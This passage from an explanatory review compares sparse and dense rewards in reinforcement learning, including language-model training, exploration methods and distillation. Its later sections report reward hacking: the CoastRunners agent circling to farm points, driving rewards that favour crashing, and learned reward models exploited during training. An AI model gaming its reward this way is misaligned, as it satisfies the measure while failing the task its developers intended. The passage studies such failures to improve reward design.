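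Xiao and colleagues tested the models on RULER, a separate benchmark of how well a model uses long texts. Training with partial credit raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 58.8 to 67.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-1M's from 68.9 to 72.2. Llama did about as well with the sparse reward, but Qwen did much worse. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training became unstable because positive rewards were scarce.

Another of their experiments casts some doubt on this. They trained each model on 5,000 documents with a fixed number of missing paragraphs, and Qwen fell below its starting score every time. It fell to 64.8 even with two missing paragraphs, where the two rewards are the same and guessing succeeds half the time. Qwen was evidently easy to damage with this kind of training, whatever the reward. The scores also don't show how quickly either model learned to order paragraphs, because RULER is a different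 task.

All the main runs began with two missing paragraphs and worked up to eight. This gradual increase helps when the reward is sparse, because a model that has learned to place two or four paragraphs will place all eight correctly far more often than one that guesses.

### Choosing database columns

In a third comparison, the sparse reward performed better. *ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to turn questions into database queries. The model first selects the relevant columns and then writes a query using only those. A query earns a reward if it returns the right result. To reward the selection step, Chen and colleagues keep a record of the column sets used in the model's successful queries.

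Under the sparse reward, a selection has to match the most common of these sets exactly. The dense reward for a selection $C$ is

$$\max_S \frac{|C \cap S|}{|S|} - 0.5\,\frac{|C \setminus U|}{|C|},$$

where $S$ ranges over the recorded sets and $U$ contains every column in any of them. The first term measures how much of some successful set the selection covers, and the second penalises columns that no successful query has used.

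Both runs started from the same model and used the same 2,913 questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, first with a separate, fixed query writer given the selected columns, and then with the whole system.

| | Column selection | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| Dense reward for selection | 62.3 | 62.1 |
| Sparse reward for selection | 64.2 | 65.3 |

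The dense formula can give full reward to a selection that includes unneeded columns, even though the step is meant to remove them. Suppose successful queries have used either columns 1 and 2 or columns 3, 4 and 5. Selecting all five earns the full reward of 1, the same as selecting only columns 1 and 2. Chen and colleagues suspect a different fault, that the model learns to make incomplete selections because these already earn a good partial score.

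Training was also unbalanced between the two jobs, which share one set of parameters. With the dense reward, updates for column selection stayed about twice as large as those for query writing through much of training, and may have crowded them out. The experiments tested only one dense formula and kept the other settings the same, so a better formula or a smaller weight might have closed the gap.

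The conditions also made the sparse reward easier to learn from. Chen and colleagues had already trained the model on examples, and they kept only questions for which 2 to 14 of its 16 trial queries worked. The target column set came from the model's own successful queries, so the model could usually produce it already.

### Paying a language model for progress

Researchers have long expected rewards for individual steps to help language models learn to reason, but until 2024 the gains were small. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) put the improvement from automatically trained process reward models at 1 to 2 per cent over outcome reward models, and argue that the process reward models measured the wrong thing.

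Earlier automatic methods scored a step by the chance of reaching the right answer from there. This mixes the quality of the step with the quality of the position before it, much as a reward equal to the value function does. Setlur and colleagues instead score the change in that chance. They also measure it for a different policy, the "prover", which takes over the solution before and after the step. In training, each step receives the credit

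$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the learner, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ is a weight. The first term is the learner's own chance of success after the step, which ordinary outcome training already estimates. The second is the improvement in the prover's chance.

Using the learner as its own prover would add nothing. The learner's advantage is its Q-value minus a baseline, and subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient update. A very strong prover is no better, because it reaches the right answer even after a useless step.

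A moderately strong prover works best because a helpful step clearly raises its chance of success. Suppose the prover makes $K$ attempts and keeps any correct one, and a step raises the learner's own chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent. With $K = 4$, the prover's chance rises from 34 to 59 per cent, but with $K = 32$ it rises only from 97 to just under 100 per cent. When Setlur and colleagues used the scores to guide a search for solutions, $K = 4$ worked better than 2 or 32.

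This reward looks like potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential, but each step gets credit only for its own progress. If it also got credit for all later progress, the intermediate terms would cancel and leave the final result minus a baseline, which is outcome training again. Preventing that cancellation makes learning faster, but it also removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The method can reward a step that helps the prover but not the learner.

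Setlur and colleagues compared reinforcement learning using progress rewards with a baseline using an outcome reward model. Both started from the same fine-tuned Gemma models, of 2 and 9 billion parameters, and were tested on mathematics problems. With progress rewards, the models reached the baseline's accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations and ended more than 7 per cent higher. The 2-billion-parameter model trained with progress rewards was also more likely than its baseline counterpart to find a correct answer when allowed up to 128 tries. With 64 tries or more, the outcome-trained model did worse than the fine-tuned model it started from, perhaps because its answers had become less varied.

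The sixfold figure compares training iterations, so it excludes the compute used to build the judge. To train one, Setlur and colleagues first sample complete solutions from the prover and then sample further endings from each intermediate step. If a solution has ten steps and the prover finishes it four times from each, one training example takes 40 partial solutions. A sixfold saving still reduces total compute in a single run if building the judge takes less than five sixths of the compute the outcome run would have used. If several runs share the judge, building it can take more compute than that and still reduce the total.

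### Step rewards from outcome labels

Developers can also obtain step rewards without labelling steps. The method PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ to predict whether a whole answer is correct, but defines the predicted score as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $\pi_\phi$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give to the answer. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the score is a sum with one term for each token $y_t$:

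$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

These terms are the dense reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME keeps updating $\pi_\phi$ on the learner's latest answers and combines the token rewards with the outcome reward. PRIME saves the cost of labels, but developers have to run and train a second model throughout.

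*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (October 2026) compares several sources of token rewards on the same training data. Its method extracts them from an existing process reward model, which was built to judge whether steps are correct. Averaged over six benchmarks, this method beat outcome-only training with GRPO, a standard method that compares each attempt with the average of its group, by 7.2 per cent. It beat PRIME by 4.7 per cent, so PRIME's gain over outcome-only training was roughly 2.5 per cent. The comparison doesn't count the work of training the process reward model.

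The difference probably reflects how well each signal locates mistakes. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, tested judges on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. EurusPRM, which uses the same kind of implicit reward as PRIME, scored 34.5 out of 100 when trained on outcome labels alone, while a judge trained on human step labels scored 56.5.

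Fan and colleagues' own judge, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 85.2. It writes out its reasoning, marks each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Training rewards only that last prediction, but the model also learns to check the steps carefully because doing so helps it predict well. It needed only 3,200 training solutions, labelled by outcome. Good step rewards may therefore be much cheaper than OpenAI's human labels in 2023, although these tests measured the quality of the judgements, not how fast a learner trains on them.

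Judging is harder for agents that take many actions. An agent can often recover from a bad search or a failed command, whereas one bad step in mathematics usually ruins the answer. The same method raised a model's accuracy at finding the first mistake in an agent's work from 43.7 to only 49.1 per cent. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) proposes rewarding each turn of a conversation instead of each token, because token rewards inferred from outcomes are noisy and often generalise poorly.

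### Distillation from a teacher

The largest reported savings come from having a stronger teacher model grade every token. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and the reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's. A token the teacher would hardly ever write gets a large penalty. Training optimizes only each token's immediate reward, so the reward horizon is 1, as in MONA.

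Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) cites the Qwen3 team's results on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 55.0 per cent to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours. Distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours. These hours don't include the GPU time used to create the teacher model.

In a more direct test, Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's score in under 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation also works with shorter answers and smaller batches, so the copy needed 50 to 100 times less computation overall.

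This comparison cleanly measures how much faster a learner can absorb a policy from dense feedback. It doesn't show that dense feedback reduces the compute needed to discover that policy, because the teacher came from the same reinforcement learning run that the student is compared with. If that run uses 1 unit of compute, the run and the student's training together use between 1.01 and 1.02 units. Thinking Machines suggests that the student needs less compute because reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while the student only has to copy the final one.

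Distillation also changes the task, because it trains the student to match the teacher, including the teacher's faults. Thinking Machines calls the reward "unhackable" because a high score always corresponds to behaviour that is likely under the teacher, but this helps only if the teacher's behaviour is good.

Sparse rewards and dense feedback can be used together. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using scarce labelled problems for sparse-reward training of a model strong enough to explore, then using dense feedback from that model to train a smaller one. Dense feedback from a teacher doesn't reliably help, though. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues at Apple) reports that it is still unclear when such feedback helps and when it harms.

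### What separates small gaps from large ones

The direct comparisons suggest that the gap in learning speed between shaped and unshaped training depends on both the learner's early success rate and the length of the task, and that neither predicts the gap alone.

| Task | Early success under the sparse reward | Decisions per attempt | Effect of the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | about half of games, through self-play | about 20,000 in the full game | about 10 times slower with one player a side; lower final rating |
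| Crystal alignment | target zones cover 1.1% of orientations | up to 50 | slower; same final performance |
| Paragraph ordering | from 1 in 2 to 1 in 40,320 by guessing | one list of 2 to 8 items | similar on one model, much worse on another |
| Column selection | 2 to 14 of 16 trial queries worked | one set of columns | better final performance |

Dota 2 shows the largest measured slowdown. Its early success rate is as high as a designer could want, but each result covers a great many decisions. In crystal alignment, the targets are small but attempts are short, and the agent trained on sparse rewards catches up. In column selection, success is frequent and the task is short, so sparse rewards cause little slowdown. The effective horizon captures both early success rate and task length better than a count of rewards does.

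The quality of the dense signal matters at least as much. In the comparison of token rewards, changing only the source of the signal raised the gain over outcome-only training from about 2.5 to 7.2 per cent. The column-selection reward was dense and easy to compute, but it made the whole system worse than it had been before training. A large measured benefit from dense rewards may therefore mean that the task is hard to learn from outcomes, or only that the dense reward was an unusually good measure of progress.

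A slower start also doesn't predict a worse final result. The crystal agent caught up, and Vasan and colleagues' simulated arm ended up faster with the flat step penalty than with the distance reward. In Dota 2, the sparse-reward run was still behind when OpenAI reported it. Such a delay may be acceptable in a cheap simulator, but on a real robot it can mean weeks of work and worn-out parts.

### Unequal tuning

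Shaped rewards often have an advantage in these comparisons because engineers chose the other settings to suit them. Oppliger and colleagues picked a maximum rotation of 10 degrees because it worked well with the distance-based reward. They used the same limit with the sparse reward, though a different one might have worked better.

Dota 2 is a less clear case than people often assume. Berner and colleagues report that they wrote the shaped reward once, from their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes when new versions came out. Some terms do look like corrections, such as a 0.6 penalty for killing an enemy player, which offsets the large rewards for the gold and experience that a kill brings. The shaped reward probably benefited more from the team developing the rest of the training system with it in place.

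The database experiment is instead biased toward sparse rewards, because Chen and colleagues designed their training schedule around them and then swapped in a dense reward for comparison.

In all of these direct comparisons, the reward the researchers had chosen for their own system did at least as well as the alternative by the end of training. OpenAI, Oppliger and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Setlur and colleagues preferred denser rewards, while Chen and colleagues preferred a sparse one. Researchers naturally keep whichever reward works better in early trials. This isn't necessarily careless, but it means the published gaps probably overstate how much a designer would gain by switching from one well-tuned reward to another.

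## Recovering the lost speed without changing the reward

Some learners take much longer than others to find a sparse reward. In the ten-cell corridor, random pressing takes 2,046 presses on average to earn the first reward, while a learner that keeps a map needs at most 65 with the same reward. Koenig and Simmons describe such a learner. If it is at the goal, it stops. Otherwise it takes the shortest known route to the nearest state with an untried action, tries that action, records where it led, and repeats.

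The delay in the corridor therefore comes from the learner, not the reward. This isn't true everywhere, because a map doesn't help in the worst case, where every sequence of actions leads through its own states. The learner also has to recognise a state when it returns to it, which is often impossible in large worlds. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that a language model's state is the prompt plus every token written so far. Each token creates a new state, so the model never returns to an old one. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that do part of what a map does in larger worlds.

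### Rewarding novelty

One approach is to reward the learner for reaching unfamiliar states. The learner trains on the task reward plus a bonus such as

$$i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}},$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of times it has visited state $s$. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This does change the reward used in training, but the designer doesn't need to know where the goal is. High starting values have a similar effect in a table, but they are hard to set in a neural network.

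Counting visits stops working in video games, where almost every screen is new in some detail. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) use prediction instead. Their method, RND, has two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has seen. Its error is small on familiar kinds of screen and large on new ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

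"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested its exploration bonus, RND, on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are hundreds of steps apart even with the best play. After about two billion frames, PPO averaged 2,497 points without the bonus and 8,152 with it, while an average human player scores 4,753. An agent trained on the bonus alone found more than half of the rooms.

RND had limits. In *Pitfall!*, another Atari game, neither agent found any positive reward. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to save two of the four keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors that give points immediately. The RND agent rarely did this.

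How much a bonus helps also depends on the rest of the learner. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same improved version of DQN. The bonuses generally did better than their inventors had reported, mostly because the learner was stronger. An older bonus based on estimated counts matched the newer ones, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames.

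In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) show that a learner also needs memory to benefit from exploring. In one of their tasks, which resembles the corridor, the agent has to follow an invisible path across a grid, and any step off the path sends it back to the start. When rewarded only for finishing, a memory network called GatedDeltaNet succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts. Adding a novelty bonus called E3B raised this to 63 per cent. With the same bonus, GRU, an older type of memory network, improved only from 14 to 18 per cent, and a network without memory fell from 6 per cent to almost zero.

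### Novelty is a proxy too

A learner can collect a novelty bonus without making any progress. In the standard example, the "noisy television", the bonus is the learner's error in predicting what it will see next, so it can collect a large bonus forever by watching a screen of random static.

Burda and colleagues found the same problem in *Montezuma's Revenge* without adding a television. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so an agent at the boundary between two rooms can't predict which room it will be in next. An agent with a bonus for prediction errors kept stepping back and forth across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, far fewer than the agent with no bonus.

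In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent control it, which greatly slowed learning. They also trained agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games. Depending on the version, these agents outscored random play in 70 to 75 per cent of the games, perhaps because designers make games that show players new things as they progress. In a few games, they did worse than random play.

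RND should be less vulnerable, because its fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, but a television that keeps showing new pictures still supplies unfamiliar screens. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried the television with it through a maze, and RND gave its largest bonuses for watching it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that an RND agent spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent trained to reach a specified goal. This continued even after the RND agent had found the goal. The television lowered the RND agent's success rate by only about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent.

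A count-based bonus fades as states become familiar, so in a small, predictable world the learner eventually receives only the task reward. E3B resets with each attempt, so it doesn't fade. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that it isn't potential-based either, so it can change the best policy. When they added a reward for each step of progress along the invisible path, a network called RetNet succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts without E3B and 61 per cent with it.

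The bonus helped much more when the task included an action penalty. A penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path left the best policy unchanged, but without the bonus all six networks stopped exploring and never succeeded. With the E3B bonus, RetNet succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts.

### Returning before exploring

A novelty bonus can lead a learner to a promising place without helping it get back there. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) identify two reasons. The learner may forget how to reach a place it left half explored (detachment), or its exploratory actions may knock it off course on the way back (derailment). If each action has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, a learner completes a 100-step route without a mistake only 0.6 per cent of the time.

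Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best route found to each. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return there without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there, for instance with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace old routes with better ones.

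The method keeps its archive small by shrinking each screen image until minor differences disappear, which groups similar screens into one "cell". *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced the method, compares it to lighting a house one room at a time, working outwards from the rooms already lit.

The search produces fixed lists of actions, which would fail if anything in the game changed. A second phase uses them as demonstrations to train a policy that copes with random disturbances. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, these policies averaged 43,791 points, compared with a previous best of 11,618. Defining the cells by room, position, level and keys raised the average to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. This version uses the designer's knowledge to guide where the learner searches, but the score still comes entirely from the game.

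A robot experiment separates the effect of returning from that of seeking novelty. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and place it on a particular shelf, and it earned a reward only if it succeeded. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames. A learner with a count-based bonus also earned none, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained for 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's search phase. It never learned to grasp reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and the policies trained on those solutions succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

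A simulator can easily restore a saved state, but a robot in a kitchen can't. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to saved states by following a learned policy. Better search doesn't correct an incomplete reward. Some solutions placed the object gently on the shelf and others threw it, but both received the same reward.

### Learning from failed attempts

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way to learn from attempts that earn no reward. A hockey player who misses the net to the right has still learned how to hit a puck to that spot. Their method applies this idea to a learner that receives its goal as an input. After a failed attempt, it stores each move twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal the attempt did reach, and recalculates the reward for the second goal. In the corridor, an attempt that got as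 far as the fourth cell would count as a success at reaching that cell, so the learner would learn the first three presses from it.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tested the method on a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the learner receives −1 per step until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so a learner that explores at random will practically never find the target. DQN solved the task for up to 13 bits without hindsight replay and up to 50 with it.

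They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The standard learner solved none of these tasks, and adding a count-based bonus helped only a little, and only on sliding. With hindsight replay, the learner solved all three almost perfectly, though for picking up the box it also needed half of the training attempts to begin with the box already in the gripper.

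When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the sparse reward with rewards based on the distance between the object and its target, the learner failed at all three tasks, with or without hindsight replay. They give two possible reasons. The first is that the new rewards favoured reducing the distance, while success required finishing within a few centimetres of the target. The second is that the new rewards penalised moving the box the wrong way, and some agents learned not to touch it at all.

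This is good evidence against simple distance rewards, but not against shaping in general. Other researchers had taught a robot to stack bricks with a carefully weighted reward of five terms. Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the task reward with distance rewards, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping didn't apply.

Hindsight replay adds no proxy, because it scores every stored move by the real success rule for some goal. It mainly requires that failed attempts at one goal be useful for learning others. This is true when the goals are positions on a table, but a wrong answer to a maths problem is rarely the right answer to another problem worth solving.

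### Starting near the goal

If the designer has a demonstration, the learner can begin near its end. In the corridor, it would start in the last cell and need at most two attempts to find the correct button. It would then start one cell earlier, where it has only that cell's button to learn, and so on back to the start. If every wrong press ends the attempt, the learner needs at most 20 attempts and 65 presses, the same number of presses as the learner with a map. Go-Explore's second phase works similarly, using demonstrations from its own search.

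In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this to language models. The model receives a problem with most of a correct solution and has to finish it, and training rewards only the final answer. When the starting point moved back in five or six stages, the model overfitted to the easy early stages, and its performance fell whenever the stage changed. Mixing all the starting points throughout training worked better. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, Llama2-7B scored 44.7 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning, 47.7 with stages and 50.5 with mixed starting points.

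The 50.5 per cent also depended on a small proxy reward of 0.2 for any wrong answer that was a number. Without this reward, the mixed method scored 44.6, no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. With a reward of 0.3 it scored 45.4, and Xi and colleagues suspect that the model was giving any number instead of working out the right one.

### Why pre-training changes the problem

Pre-training gives a language model habits that already often lead to success when reinforcement learning begins. A learner that presses the correct button 90 per cent of the time gets out of ten cells in 35 per cent of its ten-press attempts, compared with 0.1 per cent for random pressing. For 40 cells, the success rates are 1.5 per cent and about one in a trillion. A good enough starting policy can therefore replace both shaping and special exploration methods. Tests of PPO with pre-trained policies also suggested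 this.

Current practice relies heavily on this. Yang and colleagues describe a typical sequence of pre-training, training on example answers, and then reinforcement learning, usually with a reward only at the end of each answer. The model explores by sampling different answers, though developers also use tree search, curricula and bonuses for randomness.

A model can also keep habits from its training text that don't affect correctness, because a reward for correct answers gives no direct reason to change them. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the starting model, which rewards it for keeping those habits. Because the penalty depends on the model's choice of tokens, it is also an action term. Xi and colleagues found that preserving the old habits helped up to a point. Their model's score fell to 46.6 per cent when they removed the penalty and to 44.1 per cent when they doubled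 it.

### When the starting model never succeeds

Pre-training doesn't help reinforcement learning on problems that the model always gets wrong. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied this with a small language model that had to find a path in a star-shaped graph. The model never found the correct path in the hard graphs, which had ten branches of ten nodes each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't raise its success rate above zero, and neither did a method that encourages varied answers or two methods that reward individual steps, including the progress rewards that Setlur and colleagues had used to speed up maths training.

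The step rewards failed because both methods score a step by how much it raises the chance of finishing correctly. If every attempt to finish fails both before and after the step, the score is zero, and the step reward gives the learner no more information than the outcome reward. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models, which could solve 65 or 85 per cent of the hard graphs, to judge the steps. About half or more of the steps now received a nonzero score, but the learner still failed and often just repeated the same characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger models' approaches were too different from the learner's.

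Adding easier graphs worked without changing the algorithm or the reward. When half the examples had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard graphs too. But the easier examples had to require the same skills as the hard ones. With two-branch graphs, the model learned to check only two branches, and with branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Both shortcuts earned full reward on the easy graphs but failed on the hard ones. Mixing all the available difficulties avoided guessing which would help.

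Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found that easy problems had the opposite effect in maths. They collected 256 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. Rewarding the model for choosing words more randomly made its output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Training it to succeed at least once in several attempts did worse than ordinary training.

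Their own method gives the model the beginning of a human solution, called a prefix, and asks it to continue. They try several prefixes and use the shortest one that leads to at least one success, and they train on equal numbers of problems with and without a prefix. The table shows results without prefixes on the 256 training problems and on AIME 2025, a separate competition.

| Training | Hard problems, one try | Hard problems, 16 tries | AIME 2025, one try |
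|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Hard problems only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Hard problems, with prefixes | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| Hard problems with prefixes, and 1,000 easy ones | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |

The first row shows that the starting success rate was slightly above zero. A model that solves a problem once in 200 tries, on average, has about an even chance of failing 128 times in a row. This helps explain why ordinary training made so much progress on the hard problems but none on the graphs.

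The easy maths problems improved the AIME score but held back learning on the hard set. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving the problems that already earn rewards at the expense of those that don't. In a test with two problems, an unrelated easy problem delayed learning of the hard one much more than a related one did. This may explain the conflict with the graph results, since a five-branch graph requires the same procedure as a ten-branch graph, while two maths problems may have little in common.

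The human solutions helped when the model was given prefixes of them as hints, but training it to imitate them lowered its AIME score by 14 points. Imitation replaced the model's own way of reasoning with one it couldn't use well. With prefixes, the model earned rewards only for its own continuations. It often went back over the given steps, which seems to have helped it reach them later without a prefix. When the researchers told it not to repeat any of the prefix, it did better on problems with prefixes and worse on those without. They expect that prefixes won't be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, in which case developers may have to train it on the solutions.

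## Whether sparse outcome rewards resist proxies

Most methods for recovering the lost speed keep the task reward sparse. They are worth using only if a sparse reward is harder to exploit, and that depends on where the proxy is. Designers can introduce proxies in the reward shaping, in the check that decides whether an attempt succeeded, or in the sensors and files that report the state. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if that goal always coincides with the intended one during training.

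### Proxies in the shaping

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game *CoastRunners*, players race boats around a course but score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, its agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The agent repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

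The targets work like the bonus of 0.2 per cell in the corridor, and the boat circles for the same reason the bicycle agent did. A reward only for finishing would have made circling worthless. Leaving out action terms would not have helped, because the points depend on what the boat hits, not on how the player steers.

Faults like this are common in published rewards. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reviews 19 papers on self-driving cars, 13 of which shape the reward. Knox could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. For example, a car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 for the crash totals 3, while the parked car gets 0. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams who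 described how they designed these rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car learned to drive acceptably.

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

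The task reward is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97 per cent of the participants still shaped the reward, and 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards were valid, compared with only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

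One participant judged being neither hungry nor thirsty the best state and gave it a reward of 1. They gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 per step. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the states by how good they seemed and used the ranking as the reward, which resembles the confusion of reward with value that Marklund and colleagues describe. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

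Trial and error also fitted the reward to one learner. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a larger experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the agent did at the task during training. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

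In a further test of 107 rewards that participants wrote, the plain task reward was the best for two of the four algorithms, PPO and A2C. Booth and colleagues summed performance over all of training, so this result includes learning speed. Shaping therefore gave these two algorithms no benefit to offset its risks, though the grid is small and the task reward is easy to find.

### When two rewards are unhackable

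Skalse and colleagues proved how rarely a proxy is completely safe. Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. Their proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Two rewards are two sets of weights on the same counts. If policies can vary slightly in every direction, and the weights favour different directions, some small change improves one sum and worsens the other.

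Their Theorem 1 states that, on any set of policies with this freedom, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. The theorem still applies if we consider only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies, because those policies can vary slightly in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies are limited to a finite list, every reward has a useful unhackable proxy that is not just a copy of it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem, which fails as originally stated if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line.

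Their cleaning robot example shows the difference. Three rooms matter equally, but the robot's proxy reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, leaving out the kitchen. The proxy is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or not, but becomes hackable if the robot can decide by tossing a coin. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic half the time, scores 1.5 on the true reward and 0.5 on the proxy. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

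Potential-based shaping passes this strict test, because it shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. Any other shaping passes only if, in that environment, it happens to add a constant plus a multiple of the task return, without reversing the ranking. The corridor bonus of 0.1 per cell fails, although it leaves the best policy unchanged. With the bonus, random pressing returns about 0.5 and looping forever returns 0.94. A learner that switches from random pressing to looping therefore raises its shaped return but loses its small chance of getting out.

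*Correlated Proxies* sets a looser standard, under which a proxy is unacceptable only if it causes actual harm. The same bonus meets that standard, because the best policy under the bonus still walks straight out.

The theorem also applies to sparse and state-only proxies. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, the true reward falls off smoothly with distance from the best position, while the proxy gives full reward within a certain distance and nothing beyond it. Suppose three positions have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the proxy gives them 1, 1 and 0. A 50/50 gamble between the first and third positions has a higher expected true reward than staying in the second (0.55 against 0.5) but a lower expected proxy reward (0.5 against 1). Replacing a graded result with pass or fail therefore creates a hackable proxy, even without shaping. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable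 rewards are far from certain to lead to hacking, so experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

### Learned judges of steps

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, because developers often want to use another model to judge the steps. The company DeepSeek decided against this for its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that learned reward models became open to hacking during large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. The company instead used fixed rules that check the final answer or run the code against tests, along with a few format requirements. With these rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

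*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists two more reasons for dropping process rewards. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

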